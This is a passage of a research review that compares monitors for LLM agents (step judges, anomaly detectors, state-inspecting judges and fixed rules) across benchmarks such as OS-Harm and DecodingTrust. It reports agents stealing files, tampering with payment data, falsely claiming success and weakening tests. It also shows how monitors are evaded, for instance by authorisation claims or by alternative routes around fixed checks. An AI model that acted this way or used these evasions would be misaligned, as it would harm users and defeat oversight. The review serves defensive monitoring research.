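The benchmark was built from successful runs of 13 kinds of task, including mathematics, web browsing and household robotics, by inserting an error at a chosen step. A language model then wrote the rest of the run to follow from the error. The benchmark contains 63,484 runs, half of them faulty. Some errors made the task fail. Others only wasted steps, for instance by cleaning the same object twice, or kept the agent going when it should have stopped. The benchmark therefore covers poor work in general, much of it harmless.

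General-purpose models with 4 to 8 billion parameters identified the exact error in only 3% to 9% of cases. After training, a 4-billion-parameter model did so in 54%, with a detection recall of 82% and a precision of 83%. The precision was measured on a test set in which half the runs were faulty.

A correct answer had to give the right step number and describe the error in words that resembled the reference text. Liu and colleagues added the second condition because models could score about 71.5% on location while often guessing the right number without having found the error. Any benchmark that scores only the position of a step could have the same problem. However, the second condition compares strings of characters, so an untrained model may fail because it describes the same error differently, while a trained model learns the expected phrasing. Some of the improvement from under 10%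 to 54% may therefore come from learning that phrasing.

Detecting errors carried over to new kinds of task better than locating them did. When Liu and colleagues left household robotics out of the training data, the model's F1 score for detection there barely changed, at 83 against 84, but its success rate in identifying the exact error fell from 53% to 38%. A company that trains such a model on its own agents could expect it to detect errors in a new type of task more reliably than it locates where they began.

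### Trading misses for false alarms

Step-by-step judges also have a problem that affects LLM monitors in general. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 1,505 responses that contained misbehaviour, each paired with a harmless response to the same request. The misbehaviour included writing insecure code, agreeing with the user's mistaken beliefs and cheating on the measure of success. The monitors gave one verdict per response, so the test has no step labels and doesn't measure delay.

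Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54. That leaves about 70% of the variation unexplained, and some models were worse than others on both measures. Much of the pattern probably reflects how readily each model flags behavior as suspicious.

Changing the instructions can move that line. Yang and colleagues compared a plain request for a verdict with one that also asked the monitor to quote evidence:

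| Monitor | Miss rate, plain | Miss rate, with evidence | False alarms, plain | False alarms, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 7% | 36% | 58% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 25% | 32% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 13% | 41% | 53% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 20% | 39% | 36% |

Requiring evidence made three of the four models less careful about raising alarms, perhaps because a monitor looking for something to quote will usually find it. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed half as many cases with the requirement, but an alarm from it multiplied the odds of misbehaviour by only 1.6, down from 2.4. Qwen3-14B improved on both measures, so reducing misses doesn't have to make alarms less informative.

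Training a monitor on one kind of misbehaviour did not improve its detection of another. After a small model was trained on examples of insecure code, its miss rate on such code fell from 59% to almost zero, with 3% false alarms, but its miss rate on code that cheated the specification rose to 86%. StepShield's filter failed similarly on clean runs from new templates. Results on familiar kinds of harm therefore poorly predict how a monitor will perform on new ones.

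### How reliable the onset labels are

In all the benchmarks with step labels, the labels are only as reliable as the process that produced them. The main text of the StepShield paper states that four annotators with security experience reviewed every run. An appendix describes a more limited review, in which authors of the paper checked the runs flagged by the separate LLM and a 20% sample of the rest. Their agreement on the onset had a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is high, but the reviewers belonged to the team that had designed the violations.

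Inserting errors at a known step avoids most, but not all, of this judgement. Reviewers who checked 500 of Liu and colleagues' runs agreed with the recorded location of the error in 94.5% of cases. An inserted change doesn't always become an error at the step where it was inserted. A wasteful loop, for example, could be said to begin when the agent first turns back or when it first repeats an action.

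Mistakes of this size can't explain a gap as large as the one between 23% and 89% in early intervention. They could matter when comparing two good judges, such as Claude Opus 4 (93% on StepShield) and GPT-4.1-mini (89%), because shifting an onset by one step can move an alarm into or out of the window.

Human reviewers are also an imperfect reference. Three security engineers reviewed 100 of StepShield's rogue runs and had a joint early intervention rate of 92%. They read only rogue runs, so it is unknown how often they would have flagged clean ones.

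The definition of onset can matter more than the accuracy of the labels. Under the annotation guidelines in the first version of the StepShield paper, reviewers had to treat an ambiguous step as harmless and, if a later step resolved the ambiguity, mark that step as the onset. In the database run from the first section, this puts the onset at the upload, even if the agent had already decided to steal the table when it made the archive. A monitor that flagged the archive would get no credit for early intervention. The rule sensibly denies monitors credit for lucky guesses, but it also shortens the measured delay for harm that builds up gradually. If an agent weakens one test after another over 50 steps, reviewers could reasonably place the onset at the first change or at the tenth, and that choice would change the measured delay of the same alarm by nine steps.

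## Experiments with detectors that read many steps

Papers on sequence-level monitors usually compare a new detector with a simpler one that reads less of the run. The two detectors also tend to differ in their training data or in what they measure at each step, so a better result may not come from reading more steps.

### Adding up surprise

The most detailed comparison is in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, by Sunny Dubey. It covers 2,823 agent runs by three small open models and one commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of these runs, 770 used real tools. In many runs Dubey caused the failure on purpose, for example by corrupting a tool's results or trapping the agent in a loop, and so knew when it began.

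The detectors receive 43 numbers per step and don't interpret text as an LLM judge does. Of these numbers, 32 summarise the step's text, four describe how confident the agent's model was in its wording, and the rest record details such as the type of action, how long it took and whether it caused an error. Dubey trained the detectors only on healthy runs, so they are anomaly detectors.

The memoryless detector measures how far each step is from a typical healthy one, using the Mahalanobis distance described earlier for snapshots. It raises an alarm when any single step is far enough away. The accumulating detector uses an echo state network, which has fixed random connections and an internal state that retains traces of earlier steps. The network predicts the numbers for the next step, and a large prediction error counts as surprise. A CUSUM rule adds up the surprise over time, with separate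 sums for text, confidence and action details. The detector raises an alarm when any of the three sums reaches the threshold.

In 1,002 runs with deliberate failures, the accumulating detector caught 64% and the memoryless one 43%. The size of the advantage depended on how many steps the run still had after onset:

| Steps left after onset | Accumulating detector's advantage in recall |
|---|---|
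| 3 or fewer | 9 points |
| 4 to 8 | 14 points |
| 9 or more | 40 points |

The theory of detection delay predicts this, and the Gemini runs fit the same pattern. At the same false alarm budget, the accumulating detector caught 38% of failures in the Gemini runs and 57% in comparable runs by a local model. But the typical failed Gemini run had only four steps left after onset, compared with eight for the local model. Among runs with similar numbers of steps left, recall was almost equal, at 53% and 56%.

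Memory probably doesn't explain the whole advantage. In a simulation, Dubey found that most of the accumulating detector's margin came from keeping the three kinds of data separate, not from the echo state network. A detector without memory could keep them separate too. A more conventional recurrent network did even better when its data was also kept separate. Separate sums help because a change in the four confidence numbers is easy to miss when a detector averages them with 39 others.

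The nine-point advantage in runs with three or fewer steps left may come mostly from such differences in scoring, since the detector has little time to accumulate evidence. The rise from 9 points to 40 is better evidence that memory helps, although failures that leave many steps may also be of a different kind from those that end a run quickly. In two sets of short runs, a memoryless detector did better overall, with AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.67, compared with 0.78 and 0.56 for the detector with memory.

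### When runs end soon after onset

On another project's runs, the accumulating detector caught only 4.8% of failures at a 5% false alarm budget, mostly because few runs continued long after onset. Most failed runs ended within three steps of onset, and neither the accumulating detector nor the memoryless one caught any of those. Only 53 of the 771 failed runs (7%) had nine or more steps left after onset. The accumulating detector caught 27 of those (51%), three times as many as the memoryless one, and these 27 made up nearly three quarters of all the failures it caught.

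Late evidence may be common, since *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) reports that only a small share of the turns in dialogues and agent runs are highly relevant to the eventual failure, and that these turns tend to come late. A detector that accumulates evidence across steps is therefore a poor choice for short tasks.

### Refitting for each agent

Dubey also fitted the detector to runs by Qwen 2.5 and applied it to runs by Llama 3.1, with the same tasks, tools and deliberate failures. The AUROC was 0.527, barely better than guessing, and the detector flagged 75% of healthy runs. Refitting it on healthy Llama runs raised the AUROC to 0.885, so the Llama runs weren't unusually hard to monitor. The original detector had learned what was normal for Qwen and therefore flagged Llama's ordinary behaviour as abnormal.

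Refitting takes 1.7 seconds of computing, but the operator first has to collect at least 15 runs and confirm that they are healthy. This has to be done again after any change to the model, the tools or the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is. Even a refitted detector may raise many false alarms. In one set of high-temperature runs where failures arose naturally, the detector flagged 36% of the healthy runs, although it had been fitted at the same temperature.

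### Failures it missed and rules that caught them

The accumulating detector detected changes in behaviour well but wrong content poorly. Across nine collections of runs, it caught between 48% and 100% of loops. It caught at most 20% of the cases in which a tool returned the wrong document. An agent that reads the wrong document may carry on as usual, so its steps look normal. On an outside set of 604 runs labelled safe or unsafe, the detector caught 51% of the runs in which the agent used excessive privileges, but only 4% of those with inaccurate information.

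Reading more steps helped little when a tool returned garbled data. In 58 such runs, the memoryless detector caught 7% and the accumulating detector caught 14%. Recall rose to 90% when Dubey added nine measurements of the content of tool results. The detectors had lacked information about each step that reading more steps couldn't supply.

Every detector that relied on surprise at each step also missed slow drift away from the user's goal. If each step follows predictably from the last, there is almost no surprise to add up, so accumulation does little to reveal the gradual change it should help detect.

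Dubey then tried specification checks on tasks where the agent had to report a total. One rule recalculates the total from the tool results that the agent received. Another confirms that the agent made every call the task requires. On the same runs, the results were:

| Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms in healthy runs |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detector | 54% | 11 of 63 (17%) |
| Rule for totals | 60% | 0 of 63 |
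| Rules for totals and required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |

Dubey wrote the rules after inspecting failures in these runs, which gave the rules an advantage. On 120 later runs, with the rules unchanged, the rule for totals caught 54% of failures and the two rules together caught 93%, with no false alarms in 64 healthy runs. These samples are small, and the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 5%, but the rules clearly did better here.

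These rules work because a short program can check the task's answer. Nobody could write an equivalent rule for "make this code easier to read". The rule for totals also has to wait until the agent states a total, which may be at the end of the run. A third rule, which checks whether each tool result has a form that the tool can return, reacts faster. It never fired in 1,825 healthy runs, and of the 218 failures it caught, it caught 215 within one step of onset. However, it caught only 46% of corrupted results.

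A late alarm can still be useful if nobody has acted on the answer yet. Dubey took 55 runs with wrong answers, returned the agent to an earlier step and told it only which check had failed. The agent then succeeded in 45% of cases, compared with 16% when it simply tried again.

### The same judge with more history

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of history. In part of the benchmark, a user splits a harmful request into parts that look harmless separately. An LLM monitor, Google's Gemma 4, rated how suspicious the agent's current action was. With a false positive rate of at most 10%, it caught 78% of the harmful runs when it read only the current message and 94% when it also read everything before it, and the AUROC rose from 0.904 to 0.952. The same model rated the current action in both cases, so the gain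 comes from reading the earlier messages.

Timing improved less. Pramod and colleagues counted an alarm as well timed if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and before it completed the harmful goal, typically a span of about ten messages. Even with the most favourable threshold, the first alarm was well timed in only 33% of harmful runs when the detector had no history and 43% when it did. Both figures are somewhat optimistic because the thresholds were tuned on the test data. Most badly timed alarms came too early, often during preparatory steps that did no direct harm.

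A monitor's performance can depend more on what it is asked to judge than on how much it reads. Another version read the full history but rated the intent behind the whole conversation rather than the agent's current action. It was slightly better at catching divided requests, with a recall of 96%. But on runs where a malicious instruction was hidden in a tool's output, such as an email, its AUROC was 0.521, which is close to guessing. The version that rated the agent's action read the same history and reached 0.985 on those runs. The harmless runs in this test also contained the hidden instruction, but the agent ignored it, so a monitor that reacts to the instruction itself can't separate them from the harmful runs.

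Longer histories can also make monitors less accurate. *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm* tested LLM monitors on 50 tasks divided in this way. Their accuracy reached 86% but fell drastically when unrelated harmless steps were mixed in, and more capable models weren't reliably better. *Paranoid Monitors* reports that in transcripts of more than 30,000 tokens, standard monitors gave harmless runs higher suspicion scores than harmful ones. Earlier steps seem to help when they are relevant and few enough for the monitor to connect.

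### Learning from how runs end

Dubey's detectors are trained without examples of failure, whereas *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small recurrent network on both failed and successful runs. Nobody has to mark where each failure began. After each step, the network predicts whether the run will end in failure within a chosen number of further steps. The data came from about 62,000 runs on four benchmarks, which include web browsing, customer service and command-line work.

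Huang and colleagues set the threshold to flag about 10% of successful runs, and the actual rates in the results below ranged from 7% to 12%. "Lead" is the share of the run remaining when the alarm sounds, averaged over all failed runs, with missed runs counted as zero.

| Benchmark | Recall, failure within 3 steps | Lead | Recall, failure at any later point | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 51% | 4% | 66% | 40% |
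| τ²-Bench | 99.7% | 17% | 88% | 55% |
| SkillsBench | 74% | 6% | 70% | 56% |
| TerminalBench | 96% | 22% | 88% | 62% |

Predicting further ahead gives a much earlier warning but usually lowers recall somewhat. High recall means little if the warnings come late. A simple anomaly detector caught every failed run on three of the benchmarks with a similar false alarm rate, but its lead was only 4% to 8%.

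A long lead isn't the same as a short detection delay. Without onset labels, an alarm at step 2 of a hard task counts as a long lead even if the agent hasn't made a mistake yet. Every task in the test data also appears in the training data, so the network may have partly learned which tasks agents usually fail. Huang and colleagues haven't tested the network on new tasks or agents.

The comparisons help show where the improvement comes from. They measure the area under the precision–recall curve, which rewards high precision across thresholds and equals the base rate for random guessing. PrefixGuard's average score on each benchmark was 12 to 22 points higher than that of another recurrent network that received only each tool's name and status. Both networks read every step so far, so most of this gain probably comes from PrefixGuard's fuller record of each step, including the tool's arguments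 and results.

Access to earlier steps had a smaller effect. A network with this access scored about 7 points higher on τ²-Bench than one given only the current step, and about 4 points higher on SkillsBench and TerminalBench. There was no difference on WebArena.

The order of the steps mattered even less. Huang and colleagues also trained a network on the average of all the steps so far, which discards their order. A recurrent network given the same information about each step beat the averaging network in only 11 of 24 settings. Order helped most in predicting imminent failures, with a gain of more than 9 points on SkillsBench for failures within three steps.

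PrefixGuard also did far better than an LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but the comparison favors PrefixGuard because it was trained on thousands of examples and the judge was given none. Such examples show how long runs usually last, which helps in predicting whether a run will fail within three steps.

### Checking a whole plan quickly

In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) built a small recurrent network that checks whether a list of steps suits the user's task and makes sense as a sequence. Advani trained it on 5,752 good lists. For the main test, GPT-5 inserted one to three wrong steps into other good lists.

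| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Scoring time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Guard | 94% | 91% | 0.92 | 32 ms |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | 93% | 98% | 0.95 | 603 ms |
| GPT-4o mini | 89% | 97% | 0.92 | 735 ms |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77% | 94% | 0.85 | 557 ms |

The best LLM judge was slightly more accurate than Trajectory Guard, but Trajectory Guard was about 19 times faster, taking 32 milliseconds on a graphics processor. On an ordinary processor, it took 161 milliseconds. The experiment measures scoring time rather than detection delay, because the network scores a complete list of steps, though Advani describes this as real-time detection. If the agent writes out its whole plan before acting, the network can check the plan in advance. Otherwise, it can score the steps only after the last one.

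Nearly half of the test lists contained wrong steps. The figures reported for Trajectory Guard imply a false positive rate of about 5%, so if only one list in a hundred contained wrong steps, precision would be about 15%. Trajectory Guard did worse on longer lists, with an F1 score of 0.96 for two to five steps and 0.87 for more than ten. It compresses every list into 128 numbers, which leaves less room for each step as the list grows.

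Conventional anomaly detectors reached an F1 score of at most 0.69 on the same lists. They averaged the steps together, which diluted the bad ones. A version of Advani's detector that compared the steps with the task but ignored their order reached about 0.82. More than half of the improvement over the conventional detectors therefore seems to come from checking the steps against the task, and the rest from modelling the sequence. None of it comes from reading more steps, because the conventional detectors also read every step.

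### Runs as graphs

A detector can also represent a run as a graph of connected actions rather than as text. *Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) reports that this improved the detection of errors before execution by more than 5% on average over text classifiers.

*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes LivePlan, a system that uses graphs to monitor agents that fix bugs. Each distinct action is a point in the graph, and lines join the points in the order the agent took the actions, so a repeated action produces a line back to an earlier point. LivePlan also records the phase of the work, such as finding the bug, changing the code or testing the change. It then uses fixed rules to detect ten kinds of problem, including loops, long spells in one phase and attempts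 to submit a change without testing it.

These rules check a sequence against a specification, which takes only a few milliseconds. LivePlan applies them before the next action runs, so it can also block that action. It does this for serious problems and gives the agent advice, sometimes from another LLM. For milder problems, it gives the advice but lets the action proceed.

Liu and colleagues measured how many bugs the agents fixed, not precision or recall. LivePlan raised the share of bugs fixed by 5 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark. On a set of hard programming problems, it called on the advising LLM in 83% to 94% of runs. An agent based on MiniMax M2.5 fixed 52.5% of these bugs without help, and LivePlan called for advice in 83% of its runs. If the agent performs about equally well each time, LivePlan must have raised an alarm in at least two thirds of the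 runs that would have succeeded anyway.

LivePlan's false alarms did little damage because an alarm mostly led to advice. If each alarm had stopped the agent, LivePlan would have been a very poor monitor. With LivePlan, the MiniMax agent failed to fix only seven of the bugs it had fixed alone. When an LLM instead reviewed the run and gave advice every five steps, the agent failed to fix 17 of those bugs and fixed fewer bugs overall.

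### Word counts against LLM judges

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied "false success", in which an agent claims to have finished a task that it hasn't, such as when a customer service agent announces a refund that isn't in the database. The main data set has 9,876 customer service runs by eight models. Advani classified 616 of these runs as false successes.

The detector was a small classifier that counts words and pairs of words. It learned from labelled examples which words and pairs distinguish false success from real success. On tasks absent from its training data, it had an AUROC of 0.83. Advani also tried five LLM judges with several sets of instructions, and none scored above 0.64. The classifier took about 1 millisecond per run, while a judge took about 4 seconds.

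When each detector flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier had 72% recall and 50% precision, and the best judge had 13% recall and 58% precision. These figures aren't directly comparable because false successes were much more common in the judge's test. The base rate, calculated as flag rate times precision divided by recall, was about 7% in the classifier's test and 45% in the judge's. At a 45% base rate, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can catch at most 22% of false successes.

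At a base rate of 7%, the judge's results suggest a recall of roughly 16% and a precision of about 11%. After this correction, the classifier still has much higher recall than the judge, but the judge no longer appears to have higher precision.

In a separate test, the classifier did about equally well with the full run (AUROC 0.932) and with only the agent's closing message (0.934), so its advantage over the judges didn't come from reading more. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, improved from 0.576 to 0.640 when Advani removed the closing message. Judges tended to treat confident wording as evidence that the agent had finished, and giving them the official description of what the task required didn't solve the problem. The classifier had learned from labelled examples, so its advantage comes mainly from that training. The judges were all models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones might be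 less easily misled.

A classifier that depends on word counts is also fragile. Its AUROC fell to about 0.67 when it was trained on airline tasks and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. A related classifier recovered to about 0.8 with 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain. In a preliminary test, rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style changed the verdicts of both classifiers and judges in about 20% to 25% of cases. Advani recommends using the classifier to choose runs for human review and, where the stakes are higher, checking the agent's claims directly against the environment.

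## Experiments that compare the agent's record with the state it left

Setia and colleagues tested how much inspecting the environment helps a judge decide whether an agent caused harm. A record judge read the task, the agent's tool calls and its final message. A state judge could inspect the environment with read-only tools but saw none of the agent's actions or messages. A combined judge had both the record and the tools. All three used the same definition of harm and, within each comparison, the same language model.

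The record judge also had only one call to the model to reach its verdict, whereas the other two planned their checks and used tools over many steps. Some of the state judge's advantage may therefore come from this extra work rather than from better evidence.

### The three environments

Two of the environments come from DecodingTrust-Arena, a collection of security tests for agents. In the first, an agent with shell access steals files, records keystrokes or damages data inside an isolated container. Setia and colleagues rewrote the instructions so that the agent caused the same harm in different ways, such as by copying a private file to another folder or encoding its contents. A separate checker with administrator access then inspected the container, undoing any encoding, without using the judges' verdicts. It confirmed harm in 44 of 45 runs.

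The second environment is a web browser with saved passwords and payment cards. A checker that used no language model searched every place where the browser and the website stored data and confirmed harm in 22 of 75 runs. The other runs were 39 failed attacks and 14 controls without an attack.

The third is OS-Harm, a benchmark of 150 recorded runs in which an agent operates a desktop computer. In some runs the user asks for something harmful, in some a document or email contains hidden malicious instructions, and in others the agent makes its own mistakes. Human annotators had already labelled each run from the record. The state judge reached a verdict on 147 of the runs, 61 harmful and 86 harmless.

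Because OS-Harm consists of recordings, its state judge couldn't query a live computer. It read the files that existed at the start and the text and screenshots of each recorded screen, so it could also compare one step with the next. That makes it less purely state-based than the other two state judges.

### Which harms each judge caught

The judges in the main comparison ran on versions of DeepSeek V4 Flash.

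| | File system | Browser | OS-Harm | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both judges caught it | 28 | 5 | 33 | 66 |
| State judge only | 11 | 16 | 6 | 33 |
| Record judge only | 2 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Neither | 3 | 1 | 14 | 18 |
| **Harmful runs** | 44 | 22 | 61 | 127 |
| Recall, state judge | 89% | 95% | 64% | 78% |
| Recall, record judge | 68% | 23% | 67% | 60% |
| Recall, either judge | 93% | 95% | 77% | 86% |

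The state judge did better overall, but the totals depend on the mix of tests. More than half of the harmful runs come from DecodingTrust, which counted a harm only if the checker could find its effect in the environment. On OS-Harm, where people labelled the agent's behaviour, the record judge did slightly better.

In the file system, the record judge had trouble with copies that looked routine. When only the destination of a stolen file changed, it caught four of eight cases, while the state judge caught all eight. The gap was wider in the browser, because the effect of a shell command is usually clear from its text, unlike the effect of a click. Of the 12 browser runs in which an agent tampered with saved data, the state judge caught 11 and the record judge none. In one run, the agent replaced the user's saved payment card with a fake one, and the record showed the agent writing a card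 but not that the real card was gone.

On OS-Harm, the record judge caught eight harms that the state judge missed. In these cases, the agent followed a harmful instruction but left the computer unchanged. Three were prompt injections, in which the agent obeyed instructions planted in the material it was reading. A state judge would miss the upload in the database run from the first section for the same reason.

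The choice of model also affects how well a state judge handles such cases. When Setia and colleagues repeated half of OS-Harm with GPT-4.1, the GPT-4.1 state judge detected only one of six prompt injections, while the DeepSeek state judge detected five of the same six.

Two of the 18 harms that both judges missed show the limits of checking the state only once, at the end. In one, the agent deleted documents, and the state judge had no earlier snapshot to compare with. The record contained the delete command, but the record judge didn't flag it. In the other, the agent's keystroke logger had not yet had an effect when the state judge checked. The combined judge caught both harms.

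At least one label is doubtful. The file system checker attributed a corrupted network setting to the agent, as did the record judge. But the judges that could inspect the state all reported that the corruption was there before the agent started, and the checker's own notes support them. If they are right, the record judge has only one unique catch in the file system instead of two.

### How a claim of authorisation affects the record judge

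In 27 of its 31 misses in the two DecodingTrust environments, the record judge's stated reason described the action as authorised, requested or routine. Setia and colleagues got this figure by counting key phrases and didn't check whether the judge had relied on them.

They also ran a small experiment in which the agent copied the same files with the same command in every run, and only the wording of the task changed. When the task included a request for a short confirmation of compliance, the record judge caught four of six thefts. When the task also included a description of an authorised procedure led by a security engineer, the record judge caught one of six. The state judge caught all six with both wordings.

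With six runs per version, a difference that large could easily be chance (p = 0.24). The test also made the thefts easy to recognise, because the agent copied the files into folders called "stolen_user_data" and "exfil", although the record judge missed five of six thefts even though it could read those names. The combined judge caught every theft despite being able to read the claim of authorisation, so a judge that can see the state may not need the record hidden from it.

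### False alarms and cost

Only OS-Harm has enough harmless runs with verdicts to compare false alarms. The record judge wrongly flagged 6 of 86 harmless runs (7%), and the state judge wrongly flagged 14 (16%). Flagging a run when either judge flagged it produced 15 false alarms (17%). If one run in a hundred were harmful, these rates would give a precision of about 9% for the record judge and 4% for both the state judge and the combination.

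An operator who adds a state judge to a record judge gains the alarms that only the state judge raises. On this benchmark, those alarms were no evidence of harm, because they occurred in about 10% of both the harmful runs (six of 61) and the harmless ones (nine of 86). The GPT-4.1 judges did little better, with such alarms in five of 30 harmful runs and six of 45 harmless ones.

That result may understate the state judge's accuracy. The annotators worked from the record, so they could have labelled a run harmless when the only evidence of harm was in the environment. In the two DecodingTrust environments, all 27 alarms that only the state judge raised were correct. There were few chances for false alarms, though, because the state judge gave a verdict on only 28 harmless runs in those environments.

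In the browser, the state judge gave no verdict on 26 of the 53 harmless runs. In 18 of these it repeated the same lookup until the system stopped it, perhaps because there was nothing to find. These runs produce no false alarms if the operator ignores missing verdicts, but treating them as alarms gives a false positive rate of 49%.

Investigation is also slow and fairly expensive. With GPT-4.1, the state judge made about 26 tool calls per OS-Harm run, took 90 seconds and cost $0.51. With DeepSeek, it made about as many calls and cost under four cents, but took 148 seconds. The judges worked only on finished runs, so the study doesn't measure detection delay.

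### One judge with both sources, or two judges

Two separate judges caught more harms than one judge given both sources, though the single judge seems the simpler design. On OS-Harm, the separate judges together caught 47 of the 61 harms with 15 false alarms, while the combined judge caught 42 with 14 false alarms. In each of the other environments, the separate judges caught one more harm than the combined judge.

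Setia and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the judges investigated. Across the same 150 runs, with the same model and budget, the state judge made an average of 18.5 calls to gather evidence and the combined judge made 7.4. They interpret this to mean that a judge with an account of what happened stops checking for itself. In one browser run, the state judge found the harm, but the combined judge, which could also read the record, reported none.

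The drop in calls is large and consistent, but some of it may be harmless. A combined judge has less to look up. It also had a tool that could return the agent's reasoning, code and screen in one call, whereas the state judge had no access to the reasoning or code. Setia and colleagues report in their abstract that the combined judge missed more harms than the state judge, but their tables show this only in the browser. Over all three environments, the combined judge did no worse, missing 25 harms to the state judge's 28.

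The pair also has an advantage because two judges have two chances to raise an alarm. It uses more computing too, since the state judge alone cost about 1.7 times as much per run as the combined judge. A fairer comparison would use two combined judges, with an alarm if either fires. Setia and colleagues didn't test this, and they ran each judge only once per run, so the benefit of a second attempt is unknown. The margin was smaller with GPT-4.1. The pair caught 25 of 30 harms with eight false alarms, and the combined judge caught 23 with six.

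Separate verdicts also let an operator send disagreements to a person for review. On OS-Harm, the DeepSeek judges disagreed on 24 runs, 14 of which were harmful. They were wrong in 15% of the runs they agreed on. An operator who skipped the review and treated every alarm from either judge as correct would be wrong in 20% of runs.

Reviewing the runs on which the judges disagree works well on OS-Harm because harm is common there. The judges disagreed on 23% of harmful runs and 12% of harmless ones. At those rates, if one run in a hundred were harmful, only about 2% of the disagreements would involve harm. This review also misses the 14 harms that neither judge caught.

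### Why fixed checks miss the same harm by another route

Each DecodingTrust task has its own fixed check, a short program that looks for one expected sign of harm. For example, it might test whether a stolen file is in a particular folder under a particular name. If the agent saves the file under a different name, the check misses it.

In the file system, these checks caught 8 of the 44 harms, and the state judge caught 39. On 32 of the runs with a changed route, the checks caught none and the state judge caught 28. The browser checks caught all 15 harms that followed the original route and none of the seven that didn't, while the state judge caught 21 of the 22.

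These figures show that such checks are fragile, but not how often they would fail in practice, because Setia and colleagues chose the new routes knowing what the checks looked for. They acknowledge that the result doesn't apply to every fixed check. A program that reports any change to a protected part of the system would detect the copied file in any folder within its scope.

The specification check from the first section, "only administrators may edit the customer table", is robust for a similar reason. It describes a state that must not occur, however the agent reaches it.

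Setia and colleagues suggest running the state judge once over a large set of test runs rather than as a live monitor, because it is expensive and its verdicts can vary from run to run. They then suggest examining the cases where it disagrees with the fixed checks. Each disagreement may reveal a route that the checks miss, and a developer can then write a new check that is cheap and gives the same answer every time.

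That division of labour seems sensible, although they don't report how well checks written this way perform. If a developer only adds each newly found folder to a list, the next agent can use another folder. The judge would be more useful if developers used its discoveries to write broader rules, such as one that forbids any readable copy of a private file outside its owner's folder.

### Adding rules about state to an LLM judge

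Two other projects combine fixed rules with an LLM judge and raise an alarm if either detects a problem. *OS-Sentinel* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 204 runs, half of them unsafe, by agents operating Android phones. Many of the safe runs were corrected versions of unsafe ones, which makes the two kinds harder to tell apart.

Some rules compare a fingerprint of the phone's system files before and after each step. The fingerprint covers each file's size, owner and time of last change, and any difference triggers an alarm. Other rules search the text on the screen for sensitive words and patterns such as card numbers, so the rules don't rely on hidden state alone. The judge reads the actions and screenshots a few steps at a time.

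In one run, the agent changed a system file. The fingerprint detected the change, but nothing on the screen showed it. In another run, the agent handled bank account details without changing any system file, and only the judge flagged it.

Sun and colleagues report accuracy and F1 scores, from which recall and false positive rates follow:

| Judge model | Recall, judge alone | Recall, with rules | False alarms, judge alone | False alarms, with rules |
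|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 25% | 68% | 9% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 76% | 28% | 55% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55% | 78% | 38% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 76% | 32% | 33% |

With GPT-4o, the rules added 27 correct alarms and 27 false ones. The benchmark has equal numbers of safe and unsafe runs, so these extra alarms were no more accurate than flagging runs at random, much like the alarms that only the state judge raised on OS-Harm. The F1 score still rose by ten points because F1 does not count safe runs that were correctly left unflagged.

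The last row looks much better but is hard to reconcile with the others. The rules are the same whichever model judges the run, and the results with GPT-4o mini imply that the rules alone wrongly flagged at least 36 safe runs. Yet the rules and Claude Sonnet 4.5 together wrongly flagged only about 34.

Some false alarms came from changes the user had requested. When an agent cleared an app's cache to free up space, the fingerprint changed and the rules classed the step as destructive. Requiring the rules and the judge to agree before flagging a run removes many of these errors. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, that version wrongly flagged only about 4% of safe runs, but its recall was about 37%. Sun and colleagues prefer the more sensitive version because a false alarm only pauses the agent, while a missed deletion may be permanent. That argument is weaker if half of all harmless runs end in a pause.

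The results are worse when the detector has to identify the first unsafe step. A detector gets full marks for staying silent on a safe run or finding the exact step in an unsafe one, and partial credit for an alarm one or two steps away. A detector that never raised an alarm would score 50 out of 100, because half the runs are safe. The best version of OS-Sentinel scored 31, so it must have wrongly flagged at least 37% of the safe runs, even if it earned nothing on the unsafe ones. The theory predicts this accumulation of errors when a monitor judges each step separately.

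Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a similar combination to score coding agents in *SABER*. They ran 13 models on 716 tasks designed to tempt an agent into harm, and classed 6,015 of the 9,308 runs as harmful. Fixed rules about commands, tool calls and changes to the environment caught 70% of these. An LLM judge caught the remaining 30%, including harm that built up over several steps that each looked reasonable.

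The total behind the 70% leaves out harm that both methods missed, so the figure isn't recall in the usual sense. The total also counts the rules' false alarms as harm, because the judge can't overrule a rule. Human reviewers checked 360 runs that involved the LLM judge and agreed with the label in 97% of them. The result supports adding a judge to the rules, but it doesn't show how reliable the rules are. It also doesn't isolate the value of checking state, because many of the rules match commands.

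In one task, a user asks the agent to clear one project's old files. A convenient tool deletes the shared cache of every project, and the task's own rule fires if the agent calls that tool. The rule wouldn't fire if the agent deleted the same cache with a shell command, but Hu and colleagues also have general checks for destructive changes to files, which might catch the deletion.

### Judges that check whether a task succeeded

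Researchers have tested environment-reading judges more often on whether an agent finished its task than on whether it caused harm. For *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 516 runs that involve web research, files and databases, or office software. For all but the web research runs, they repeated the agent's actions to rebuild the final state and let the judge explore it.

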